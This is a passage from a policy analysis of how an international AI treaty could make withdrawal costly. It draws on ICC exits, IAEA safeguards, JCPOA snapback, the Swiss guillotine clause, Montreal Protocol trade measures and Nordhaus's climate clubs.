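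Burundi shows how much this cooperation mattered. Its legal position was weaker than Duterte's, because the judges authorised an investigation before its exit took effect in October 2017 and held that it would still have to cooperate after leaving. Yet Ochoa reports that murders, disappearances and torture have continued there with almost no punishment. A court cannot make the present government obey, but it can keep a case open for years, which is valuable if a government later changes its mind.

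A powerful state can also retaliate against the court. The Trump administration has imposed sanctions on the ICC and its staff, and ABC News describes the administration's aim as dismantling the court. An AI treaty's tribunal would face the same risk if it ruled against a leading AI state.

### Nuclear inspections and supplied equipment

Non-nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept comprehensive safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks all the nuclear material in a country. The agency's standard agreement remains in force only while the state belongs to the treaty, so a state that withdraws on three months' notice can end the inspections too. They would then no longer cover anything the state built or bought as a member.

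Older IAEA inspection agreements cover particular reactors or supplies of fuel. India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, still have agreements of this type. Since the 1970s the IAEA has normally tied their duration to the supplied items, so inspections last as long as the items remain in use. A comprehensive agreement normally suspends a country's older ones, which should apply again if the comprehensive one lapses. A state that left the treaty might therefore still have to accept inspections at an imported reactor but not at a plant it had built itself.

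Scholars have looked for a way to continue comprehensive inspections without a new agreement. Helfer cites a 1994 article by A. F. Perez on a continuing right to IAEA safeguards after withdrawal. But Article 70 of the Vienna Convention protects rights that a treaty has already created, and a state can reply that the treaty had not yet created a right to next year's inspections.

Governments have mostly tried to put obligations that survive withdrawal into supply contracts, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is very hard to amend. In Resolution 1887 (2009), the Security Council encouraged exporters to require that, if a buyer ended its safeguards agreement, safeguards would continue on what they had supplied and on nuclear material made with it, and to reserve a right to take the goods back. US law had already required such terms in many American nuclear cooperation agreements since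 1978. The resolution does not require exporters to do either, and a permanent member can veto any other Council action on a withdrawal.

Suppliers are well placed to enforce these obligations because they can stop sending fuel, parts and expertise. This works well on a state that still needs them, but it doesn't recover what the state already has. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor and the plutonium. North Korea depended even less on suppliers, because it had built its main plutonium reactor itself. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, shortly before announcing its withdrawal, and no supplier could have stopped it by exercising a right of return.

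### What could survive in an AI treaty

First, any unfinished inquiry should continue after a state leaves. Suppose inspectors suspect a secret training run and ask for an explanation, and the state gives notice of withdrawal the next day. The Philippine case took years partly because the Rome Statute did not define a "matter" under consideration. An AI treaty could specify that a written request for clarification opens a case, that the case continues after exit, and that the state must keep its computer logs until the case closes. Other members may also need more time to discover violations, so the treaty might let them open new cases about the state's membership years for a fixed period after exit.

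That would settle who was at fault, but it is harder to decide what a former member must keep doing. Four duties could plausibly survive withdrawal.

A treaty could require a state to keep admitting inspectors to its declared data centres after it withdraws, but inspectors need the state's permission to enter, and a government that left to escape the treaty's limits is unlikely to give it. Satellites can show a site growing but not what its chips are computing. If the country imports its chips, the exporting governments could enforce the duty by refusing new chips and spare parts until inspectors returned, much as nuclear suppliers do. That threat is weaker against the United States and China, which have their own chip industries. However, data centres that their companies own abroad can still be inspected. French authorities can inspect an American-owned data centre in France, and French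 courts can enforce the inspection order, whether or not the United States is still a member.

Limits on chips acquired during membership could stay on each chip after the state leaves, as nuclear safeguards stay on a supplied reactor. They could also cover any model trained on the chip, as safeguards cover plutonium made in the reactor. The limits would end when the state scrapped the chip, probably much sooner than the 20 years for which the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments after a state withdraws.

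A fixed limit on the size of training runs would also weaken as algorithms improved. Members would want to lower it, but a former member would have no vote on the change and could fairly object that it had never agreed to the lower limit. Negotiators could avoid this by writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty, though that would make the treaty harder for a government to sign.

Exporters could enforce these limits against an importing state. Taiwan and the Netherlands might in theory do so against the United States by withholding new chips and chip-making machines, but both rely on American military protection. Chips that China had made itself would have no outside supplier. Without locks built into the hardware, other governments could respond only with sanctions or force.

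**Return or deletion of shared models.** Unlike a reactor part, an AI model can be copied, so a state that returns one copy may still have others. Inspectors could watch officials wipe a server without knowing whether another server held the model. If a company used a copy commercially, the model's owner could sue in any member country where the company did business. Nobody could do much about an intelligence agency that kept a copy for its own use. Members would be safer keeping shared models on servers they controlled and granting access from there, so that a departing state had no copy to return or delete.

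**Confidentiality.** Each member would learn a good deal from inspections about the others' data centres, security and perhaps their algorithms. The treaty body could bind its staff personally to secrecy for life, and members' courts could punish any former inspector within their reach who broke that promise. Between the United States and China, enforcement would depend mainly on reciprocity. Each would hold the other's secrets, so a state that published what it had learned would risk the other doing the same. This is the only one of the four duties that either country could enforce against the other without a supplier or a court. Reciprocity works less well against quiet misuse, because a government that applies a rival's training methods in its own laboratories may never be found out.

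The departing state's own courts could also enforce the surviving duties. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, explains that a country can validly leave a treaty while the domestic statute that implemented it stays in force, because in most countries the executive cannot repeal a statute alone. If Congress wrote the treaty's inspection rules and chip limits into American law, a president who withdrew would still be bound by that law until Congress repealed it, and American courts could apply it to American companies. Congress would have to leave out any clause that cancels the law if the executive ends the agreement, like the one in its statute on the US–Korea trade agreement.

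A president could stop enforcing the statute, so it would work better if it let others sue to enforce it, such as a state government or a competitor that had obeyed the limits. Even then, the arrangement would be uneven, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party and a leadership that had decided to withdraw could easily change or ignore the law. American negotiators could reasonably object that such a duty would bind their country more tightly than it bound China.

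## Security Council referral and the return of sanctions

Courts and chip exporters can enforce some duties against a former member, but they can do little to a state that makes its own chips and controls its own judges. The United Nations Security Council has wider powers. Once it finds a threat to international peace, it can authorise force or order every UN member to apply sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Either decision needs nine votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto it.

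The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the landmine convention all require a departing state to notify the Security Council as well as the other parties, but none of them obliges the Council to respond. When five European states left the landmine convention, the Council received their notices and imposed no penalties on them.

### Why the Council receives the notice

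According to *NPT Withdrawal*, by the American arms control lawyers Bunn and Rhinelander, American and Soviet negotiators took the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exit clause from the 1963 test ban treaty and in 1967 added a requirement to notify the Security Council. Brazil complained that this narrowed the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed, but defended the change by citing the Council's responsibility for peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it.

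Chapter VII lets the Council act on any threat to the peace, whatever a treaty says about notice, so its powers don't depend on this history. The history mainly weakens a departing state's complaint that it never agreed to such a review, but it does not secure the votes needed to act. After North Korea gave notice in 1993, four of the five permanent members and most of the other members seemed ready to demand that it stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons. China objected, so the Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors. In 2003 China insisted on negotiations and the Council did nothing. The Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 nuclear test, but they did not stop the programme.

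### Proposals for an automatic response

The 2003 withdrawal prompted proposals to settle the Council's response in advance. The table lists the main ones, all but the last taken from Bunn and Rhinelander's account.

| Proposer | What should follow a notice of withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA | An automatic review by the Council |
| A panel that the UN Secretary-General appointed | Immediate checks on whether the state had obeyed the treaty, by Council order if necessary |
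| France | Continued responsibility for past violations; return of nuclear items that other states had supplied |
| Germany | Permanent safeguards on anything gained through membership; no right to leave while in violation |
| Experts convened by Stanford and Princeton | A Council statement, made in advance, that leaving to make weapons with such items threatens the peace, with escalating measures to follow |
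| Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards | A binding resolution, also adopted in advance, under which withdrawal by a state already found in violation would automatically count as a threat to the peace |

Bunn and Rhinelander wanted the treaty's 2005 review conference to endorse several of these ideas. The Council would announce that it would examine every withdrawal, including North Korea's. It would refuse exit to a state in violation and forbid a departing state to use fissile material or production plants acquired as a member. The United States also sought tougher penalties that year. Cirincione (2005), of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, supported the American position and noted that it reflected the proposals of several other countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also published a set of options under which the Council could order a departing state to return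 supplied items, and suppliers could meet to plan joint action.

ElBaradei's review would still have left the Council to argue over each departing state, and a permanent member could protect an ally. Goldschmidt wanted the Council to decide the hardest point, whether a withdrawal is a threat to peace, before anyone knew which state would leave. A permanent member might accept a general rule if none of its allies would suffer from it. Even so, an automatic finding of a threat would not impose sanctions unless the same resolution listed them.

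The 2005 conference ended without agreement on a substantive document. In September 2009 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, in which it undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay". It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, as France had proposed, and encouraged the export conditions that remain in force after a safeguards agreement ends. It did not declare withdrawal a threat to peace, set a penalty or bar violators from withdrawing. Each permanent member could still block any action in response to a withdrawal.

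No state has given notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty since that promise was made, so it remains untested. Iran might do so. A senior member of its parliament says that bills for leaving the treaty are ready, although the foreign ministry says the government has not decided to leave, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

### How snapback reverses the veto

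In the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal also made the response to a violation much more automatic than anything in Resolution 1887. The Council endorsed it unanimously on 20 July 2015 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015).

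The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* ended the sanctions in six earlier resolutions but provided for their return. The procedure for restoring them has four steps.

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it *believes* to be "significant non-performance". It needs no ruling from inspectors and no support from other members. The deal has its own dispute procedure, with up to 35 days of talks, that a participant should use beforehand.
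2. The notification starts a 30-day clock. If no Council member proposes a draft resolution within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on whether to *continue* the relief from sanctions.
4. If it does not adopt that draft by the end of the thirtieth day, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich time. They do not reach back to contracts signed earlier, provided that those contracts complied with the deal and the earlier resolutions.

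Under the Security Council's ordinary rules, Russia can veto sanctions on Iran even if the other 14 members support them. The drafters of Resolution 2231 instead had the Council vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. Britain alone can therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing the relief. The sanctions also return if the Council is deadlocked or never votes.

The whole resolution was to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect between the parties, unless the sanctions had already returned. Iran had also declared in the deal that it would treat their return as grounds to stop meeting its own commitments, so using the mechanism would probably end the agreement it protected.

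### Washington's attempt in 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it notified the Council that Iran was violating its commitments and claimed that the 30-day period had started. Its lawyers relied on the text of Resolution 2231, which listed the United States as a participant and had never been amended. Thirteen of the other 14 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant because it had announced the end of its participation. Only the Dominican Republic supported the United States.

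Indonesia, which held the presidency that month, declined to act, and no member put the required draft to a vote. On a literal reading, a valid notification followed by no vote should have restored the sanctions, and in September Washington announced that they were back. Almost no other government applied them. The Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The countdown was automatic once it began, but the resolution did not say who would decide whether it had begun. Council members settled the matter by ignoring the notification. This was sensible, because a state that has abandoned an agreement has a weak claim to enforce it. But governments learned from the precedent that they could block an automatic penalty by refusing to recognize the notification that triggers it.

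The United States, the only state to have withdrawn, faced no penalty under the resolution for doing so. Snapback punished Iran for breaking its commitments but included no penalty for a party that stopped providing what it had promised in return. A permanent member could have vetoed any such penalty that the Council tried to add later.

### The European trigger of 2025

France, Germany and Britain (the E3) notified the Council on 28 August 2025. France told it that Iran had exceeded all the deal's limits since 2019 and had restricted inspections. Russia replied that the three had skipped the deal's dispute procedure and imposed illegal sanctions of their own (UN News, 2025). The E3 said they had opened that procedure in January 2020. Britain added that the resolution required only a participant's notification, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that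 Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*.

South Korea, the Council's president for September, proposed the draft resolution on continuing sanctions relief, which failed by a wide margin on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal by six months also failed a week later. The E3 had offered to support an extension if Iran restored inspectors' access, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and resumed serious talks. France's delegate said that Iran had refused to make concrete gestures. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, his Russian counterpart said after the vote that there had been no snapback and would be none. The 30 days ran out on the evening of 27 September in New York.

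The returning sanctions freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*. The table compares the votes on relief with two later votes.

| Date | Question before the Council | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected, so sanctions return |
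| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal for six months? | 4 | 9 | 2 | Rejected |
| 17 September 2026 | Renew the panel that monitors the sanctions? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed by Russia and China |
| 27 October 2026 | Hold a meeting on Iran? | 11 | 2 | 2 | Approved, because no veto applies to procedure |

The draft to continue sanctions relief would have failed on 19 September even without a reverse veto, because only four members supported it and it needed nine votes. The outcome still depended on which question the Council voted on. If the Council had voted on imposing sanctions, the nine members that opposed the draft could have supported them, but Russia and China would have vetoed them.

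### What has happened to the restored sanctions

Britain says that six resolutions are back in force and bind every UN member. Russia, China and Iran say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, along with all its provisions. Under the resolution, its expiry does not cancel sanctions that have already returned, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because Russia and China deny that the E3 validly started the process for restoring them. Iran repeated its position in a letter of 2 December 2026, objecting that the Secretary-General no longer had a mandate to report on the resolution, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.'s report on expired resolution 2231*.

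The Council can restore sanctions by doing nothing, but it must act to administer them. A committee of Council members should oversee the measures, with a panel of experts to investigate evasion. The Council has been unable to agree on a chair for the committee, and The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) describes the committee as effectively paralysed. Russia and China also rejected all eight candidates that the UN's staff proposed for the panel in April 2026.

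The United States tried to work around the vacancy when it held the presidency in March 2026. It took over the committee chair's functions and drafted the report that the committee must submit to the Council every 90 days, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). United Nations records show that the American delegate complained at a later meeting that two members were still blocking the report. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, and the veto nine days earlier stopped its renewal. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the committee has no fixed term, so it still exists but has no chair.

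Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, reports that Washington has since sought a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions. France has said it will study how to enforce them. NDTV mentions one model, a team of willing governments like the one that replaced the UN's North Korea panel after Russia ended the panel in 2024. Such a team can gather evidence, but it has no authority over governments that call the sanctions void. Britain accuses Russia of helping Iran evade the sanctions and of receiving Iranian-designed drones. In practice, Iran therefore bears whatever costs the states that recognise the sanctions choose to impose.

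Ordinary referral has done no better. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Council for non-compliance, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026). The veto came eight days later. At the end of October the agency's head was still asking for access to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026).

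The sanctions alone are not to blame for this failure, because two wars intervened. The IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, and another war began in 2026. The years before 2025 are more informative. Iran faced the threat of snapback throughout, yet from 2019 it exceeded the deal's limits. China's delegate argued that American sanctions had already deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised. If so, Iran had little left to lose, and a threat to take back a benefit deters a state only while it still has that benefit.

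The expiry date also shaped the European decision. The E3 waited six years after Iran's breaches began, then acted seven weeks before their power to restore sanctions would lapse. A complaint filed much after 17 September could not have completed the 30-day process in time, and Russia was due to take over the Security Council presidency in October. The deadline gave Europe leverage in August, but it left only weeks for talks and let the other side argue that the matter would soon be closed. A five-year AI agreement of the kind Finke recommends would produce a similar rush in its final months.

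### An AI treaty would need its penalties in advance

Because an AI treaty would have no earlier sanctions to restore, its members could ask the Council to adopt a standing resolution on the day the treaty took effect. The resolution would declare that frontier training outside the treaty threatens international peace, set out the penalties, and exempt every state that remained a member in good standing. A state that left would lose its exemption unless the Council voted to continue it.

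There are precedents for parts of this. In Resolution 1540 (2004) the Council imposed general rules on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Bunn and Rhinelander suggested it as a model for a resolution on withdrawals from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the AI version would be harsher, because it would also penalise countries that had never joined. If it penalised only members that withdrew, a state could avoid the penalties by never joining, and a member that left would be worse off than a country that had stayed out.

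A trade embargo against the United States or China would be so expensive for everyone else that neither would expect it to be imposed. A schedule of narrow penalties tied to AI would be a more credible threat. If the resolution treats a notice of withdrawal as the complaint, a state that gives 12 months' notice on 1 January would start the sanctions process that day.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 January | If nobody has proposed a draft to continue the exemption, the president must |
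| 31 January | The 30 days end; without a vote to continue the exemption, other states stop selling the departing state AI chips and chip-making equipment |
| 1 July | If it has not begun to dismantle its large clusters, they freeze the foreign assets of its AI developers |
| 1 January of the next year | They deny those developers data centres and cloud services abroad |

The first penalty would take effect 11 months before exit, when the government could still revoke its notice. If it did, the Council could end the penalties. With four months' notice, the first penalty would take effect three months before exit. Iran's experience suggests checking that the state would otherwise have each item on the list. China, for instance, would lose less from a ban on chip sales than most countries, since American export controls already keep many advanced chips from it.

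The notice of withdrawal makes a better trigger than "significant non-performance" because anyone can check whether a state has deposited a notice, while whether it has broken its commitments is open to argument. The United States and the E3 both faced objections to their right to complain, most of which a dated document would remove. A state could still avoid this trigger by suspending the treaty, as Russia did with New START, or by cheating. For those cases the resolution would need a second trigger, with rules on who may use it.

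The failure of 2020 suggests defining the right to complain by a state's current status. The treaty could explicitly give this right to any member that has not given notice of withdrawal, suspended the treaty or lost its rights for a breach. It should also state whether a member must go through a dispute procedure before complaining, and when that procedure counts as complete. Requiring two or three members to complain together would discourage frivolous complaints, but in a treaty run by the United States and China it would give smaller members an uncomfortable choice between the two.

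A technical body could make the trigger less political. Under Resolution 2231, sanctions relief began when the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed steps. The Council had decided the legal result in advance and left the factual question to the agency. The Coalition Technical Body in the MIRI draft could do the same for AI by reporting that a state had refused inspectors or missed a deadline for removing its chips. The report would have to come from the staff, because if it needed approval from an Executive Council that acts by consensus, the accused state could block it.

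The Iranian case suggests that the standing resolution should also provide for monitors for as long as the penalties last, with a rule for filling vacant posts when members cannot agree. Otherwise, the departing state's supporters can leave the penalties in place but remove the people who would report on compliance.

A state might have a good reason to leave, for example if a country outside the treaty was about to overtake the members. It would still need nine Security Council votes and no veto to keep its exemption, and a single permanent member could refuse out of rivalry. The drafters could let the technical body suspend the schedule when it confirmed that an outside country had started building, but this would work only if the body's staff could monitor activity in that country.

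### Could a permanent member be bound?

The standing resolution would probably be legally binding on the permanent members too. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members, including the permanent members, agree to carry out the Council's decisions. The veto protects permanent members, but they would have to give it up for this one purpose when they let the standing resolution pass. If the United States later left the treaty, voting against continuing its own exemption from sanctions would end the exemption, and voting in favour would not be enough to continue it. It could propose repealing the resolution, but China could veto the repeal. China would face the same obstacle if it left.

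Russia, Britain and France could each block the standing resolution at the start. Once it was in force, any of them could also keep penalties on the United States or China after a withdrawal by vetoing relief. The United States would therefore be giving Russia a say over American access to foreign chip-making equipment. The resolution could instead let the treaty's members end the penalties by a vote among themselves.

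The practical difficulty is greater. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. Russia and China have stalled the Iran sanctions, though neither was the target, by disputing the notification, refusing to approve experts and vetoing the panel. A permanent member facing penalties of its own would have strong reason to do the same, and would hold the Council presidency when its turn came. Its allies would have to decide whether to comply. A British government choosing between a standing resolution and its alliance with the United States would not decide on the resolution's text alone.

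A contested resolution would still give other governments some legal cover. World trade rules allow a state to restrict trade to meet its duties under the UN Charter to maintain peace. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines to a departing state, it could cite the resolution instead of justifying the ban as its own security measure. Some countries also have laws that put UN sanctions into effect at home. Legal cover would matter little to a government that did not want to act, but it would make acting easier for the others.

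The mechanism would bind other members more reliably. If a state without a veto or a chip industry of its own left, the United States and China would probably both want the penalties to hold, and together they influence most of the supply chain. Such a state would notice before signing that the penalties worked best against countries like itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons. Nearly every country eventually joined, but that took decades, and some members still resent the bargain.

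## Linked agreements and collective responses

Governments can attach serious consequences to withdrawal without going through the Security Council. They can tie the AI treaty to other agreements that a state would badly want to keep, which is called issue linkage, or they can agree in advance on joint measures by the remaining members. Linkage has the longer record, and Switzerland's relations with the European Union are the clearest example.

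### The Swiss guillotine clause

In December 1992 Swiss voters rejected membership of the European Economic Area, with 49.7 percent in favour. The area extends most of the EU's single market to a few non-members. The government then negotiated access to the market one sector at a time. The first package, known as Bilaterals I, contained seven agreements, on the free movement of people, technical barriers to trade, public procurement, agriculture, land transport, civil aviation and research. Under a guillotine clause, if one agreement is terminated, the others lapse six months later, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The bilateral approach* (2026). Switzerland therefore cannot keep the market access these agreements provide while dropping free movement, which many of its voters dislike.

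When the research agreement expired at the end of 2002, the others stayed in force because the clause applies to termination, not expiry. An AI treaty with a five-year term, like the one Finke recommends, could therefore lapse without affecting the linked agreements, unless its drafters defined a refusal to renew as termination.

Swiss voters have decided on free movement or immigration several times since the package was signed.

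| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Accept Bilaterals I | 67.2% for |
| 2005 | Extend free movement to newer EU members | 56.0% for |
| 2009 | Continue free movement and extend it to Bulgaria and Romania | 59.6% for |
| 2014 | Stop "mass immigration" | 50.3% for |
| 2020 | End free movement with the EU | 61.7% against |
| 2026 | Keep the population below 10 million | 54.8% against |

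The 2014 vote is the exception. That initiative called for immigration quotas, which would have broken the free movement agreement, but it did not order the government to terminate any agreement. Parliament avoided the conflict in December 2016 with a milder law that gave priority to job seekers registered in Switzerland. The EU accepted the law, and every agreement stayed in force. The 2020 and 2026 proposals would have led to termination, and voters rejected both.

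Under the 2026 proposal, if the population had passed 10 million before 2050, Switzerland would have had to terminate the free movement agreement two years later. The Swiss government's *Popular initiative* (2026) warned that this would void the rest of Bilaterals I and put cooperation with the EU on security and asylum in doubt. Lavanchy (2026), in *Analysis of the Swiss vote against capping the population at 10 million*, describes how the left, the centre-right and the main business associations joined forces against the Swiss People's Party, which had proposed the cap. They shared little except worry about the consequences, including the guillotine clause and a projected loss of up to 520 billion francs over 20 years. That averages 26 billion francs a year, or about 3 percent of Swiss output.

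The result has other possible explanations. Social Europe's *Switzerland Votes Down a Xenophobic Initiative* (2026) credits Swiss wage protections with keeping workers from turning against free movement. Swissinfo (2026) reports that opponents pointed to Brexit, the only precedent for ending free movement. Nobody can rerun the vote without the guillotine clause, so its effect on the result is unknown. It seems to have mattered most to parties and business groups, which understood the package and had money at stake. Even so, 45 percent of voters supported a measure that could have ended the whole package.

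The EU can also apply pressure without the clause. In 2021, Switzerland walked away from talks on a framework agreement that would have committed it to follow changes in single-market rules. The existing agreements stayed in force, but the EU published a list of areas that might suffer, including health, medical devices, agriculture and electricity, according to EU Reporter. Such agreements need regular updates, and a partner that stops updating them can let them become outdated without terminating them.

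Switzerland depends far more on the EU market than the EU depends on Switzerland, so a clause that formally binds both sides mainly restrains Switzerland. Dependence between the United States and China is not so one-sided.

### A link that runs one way

A guillotine clause, under which ending one agreement ends all the agreements linked to it, would give the parties to an AI treaty more reasons to stay but also create more ways for the treaty to end. If the United States and China linked limits on AI training to separate agreements on tariffs, minerals, student visas and farm goods, and either side ended the farm agreement over a dispute about soybeans, the limits on AI training would end too.

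Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five agreements, standing alone, has a 5 percent chance of ending in any year. The AI limits alone would have about a 23 percent chance of ending within five years. If those yearly risks stayed the same, a guillotine clause would raise that chance to about 72 percent, because the limits would survive only if all five agreements did. To avoid making the AI limits more likely to end, the clause would have to cut the yearly risk to each agreement from 5 percent to about 1 percent. It might do that, since each government would have more to lose from any single quarrel, but a smaller cut would leave the AI limits less secure than they would be without the clause.

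They could avoid the bet by making the link one-way, so that leaving the AI treaty would end the other agreements but ending one of the others would not affect the AI treaty. Bilaterals III, a package that Switzerland and the EU have since negotiated, has a one-way link for entry into force. Swiss voters may approve the agreements that stabilise existing relations and reject new ones on health, electricity and food safety, but the new ones cannot take effect without the stabilising ones, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Legal aspects of the Switzerland–EU package (Bilaterals III)* (2026).

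The new package also provides a milder response to disputes. If one side loses an arbitration and refuses to comply, the other may take proportionate compensatory measures. The Swiss Federal Council sees this as room for manoeuvre, because a party may accept the measures and keep refusing. This is close to the escape clause with a penalty that Rosendorff and Milner modelled for trade, and it would suit a ban on AI training just as poorly.

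### Trade offers and military alliances

Linkage is supposed to help states reach agreements as well as keep them. Researchers had long relied on case studies to study this, partly because treaty records leave out negotiations that failed. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) collected data on failed alliance negotiations in Europe between 1860 and 1945 and combined them with an existing database of concluded alliances. He then used matching to compare negotiations in which someone offered a trade deal with similar ones in which nobody did. Trade offers substantially raised the chance of agreement, and his dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts the increase at 36 percentage points.

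Including failed negotiations makes this stronger evidence on joining than the studies of signed treaties. But matching only accounts for features the researcher recorded. A government already keen on an alliance may have been more willing to offer trade, so some of the 36 points could reflect that keenness. The effect also varied by period, and trade offers had no positive effect in negotiations between 1815 and 1859.

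The dissertation tests whether linkage makes states keep their word by looking at buffer states, which lie between two rivals that have recently fought each other. Other states hesitate to promise such a country protection because they may soon have to provide it. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions avoided invasion and occupation more often than those in other alliances, and their allies violated the terms opportunistically less often. The dissertation concludes that linkage should help in nearly any context, which goes further than the evidence. An ally that keeps its promise to a trading partner gains a friend against a common enemy, whereas a party to an AI treaty would be restraining itself for the benefit of its main competitor.

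Poast's result is more relevant to the initial negotiations. A reluctant government may join an AI treaty to gain something outside it, such as a trade deal.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade measures

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with non-members. Article 4 required members to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and a later amendment banned exports to them starting in 1993. Members also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out or left would lose its customers and suppliers among the members.

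The members imposed these restrictions at little cost to themselves. If they had cut production while nonmembers went on producing, factories would have moved to nonmember countries and members would have imported the chemicals. The import ban protected the members' industries from that competition, so they had a strong incentive to apply it.

Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and none has left. It is hard to say how much of that the trade measures caused, because other incentives to join appeared within the same few years. In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which had an export industry to protect and less claim on the fund, also joined in 1992. Meanwhile, chemical companies were developing substitutes, which made membership cheaper. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus,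 2015) cites a comprehensive review by Barrett, which found that very few treaties on global problems induce countries to do much more than they would have done anyway, and that those that succeed include penalties from outside the treaty's own subject.

The protocol lets members trade with a non-member that can show it complies with the limits, and this rule is worth copying. A state that left an AI treaty over its inspections, but could still prove that it was not training forbidden models, would escape the restrictions, while a state that left to race ahead in AI would still face them. The protocol's limit on which goods it restricts is also worth copying. Its members considered restricting goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. AI would raise the same problem. Members could bar a departing state's chatbot from their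 markets, but they could hardly identify every drug, engine or piece of software that its models had helped to design.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes a "climate club" that would use trade restrictions to limit carbon emissions, as Article 4 did for ozone-depleting substances, but less selectively. Each member would keep a minimum domestic price on carbon dioxide. Members would trade freely with one another and put a small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, whatever their carbon content.

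The tariff is an external penalty, meaning it comes from a relationship other than the one the treaty regulates. In Barrett's models, an internal penalty, such as the remaining members resuming pollution when one leaves, holds only small groups together. A small tariff hurts the outsider and, in Nordhaus's model, slightly benefits the countries that impose it, because foreign sellers absorb part of the tariff by lowering their prices.

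He tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, which join or stay out according to their own economic interest. He ran it at four carbon prices and at tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All regions join at tariffs of 2% or more |
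| $25 | 18% | All regions join at tariffs of 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

In one of his examples, all high-income countries except the United States have joined a club with a $25 carbon price. Without a tariff on outsiders, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4 percent tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. Of that change, $36.7 billion comes from trade gains from taxing the remaining outsiders, and $15.6 billion from no longer facing the club's tariffs.

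The club treats a state that leaves the same as one that never joined, so the tariff encourages governments to join as well as to stay.

Several features of the model limit what negotiators of an AI treaty can learn from it. The most serious is that regions tend to stay out of a club with a $100 target carbon price. Stricter targets raise the cost of membership steeply, but the cost of facing a tariff stays the same, so regions choose the tariff. At medium tariff rates, so few regions join the $100 club that it achieves a lower average carbon price than the $50 club. A ban on frontier training, which is very deep in the sense that Downs and colleagues use, is closer to the $100 target than to the lowest targets in the table.

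The sums are also small compared with what a government might hope to gain from AI. If every other region belonged to the club and charged a 2 percent tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year by staying out, less than 0.1 percent of its economy in 2011, the year the model uses. A loss of that size can tip a close decision about carbon prices, but it would hardly matter to a president who believed that the country was about to win a race for superhuman AI.

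Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He would amend international trade law to authorise the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but he warns that the dangers to the trading system are so grave that the scheme is justified only if its benefits are clear. The United States or China would probably retaliate with their own tariffs, which would turn the members' small gain into a loss.

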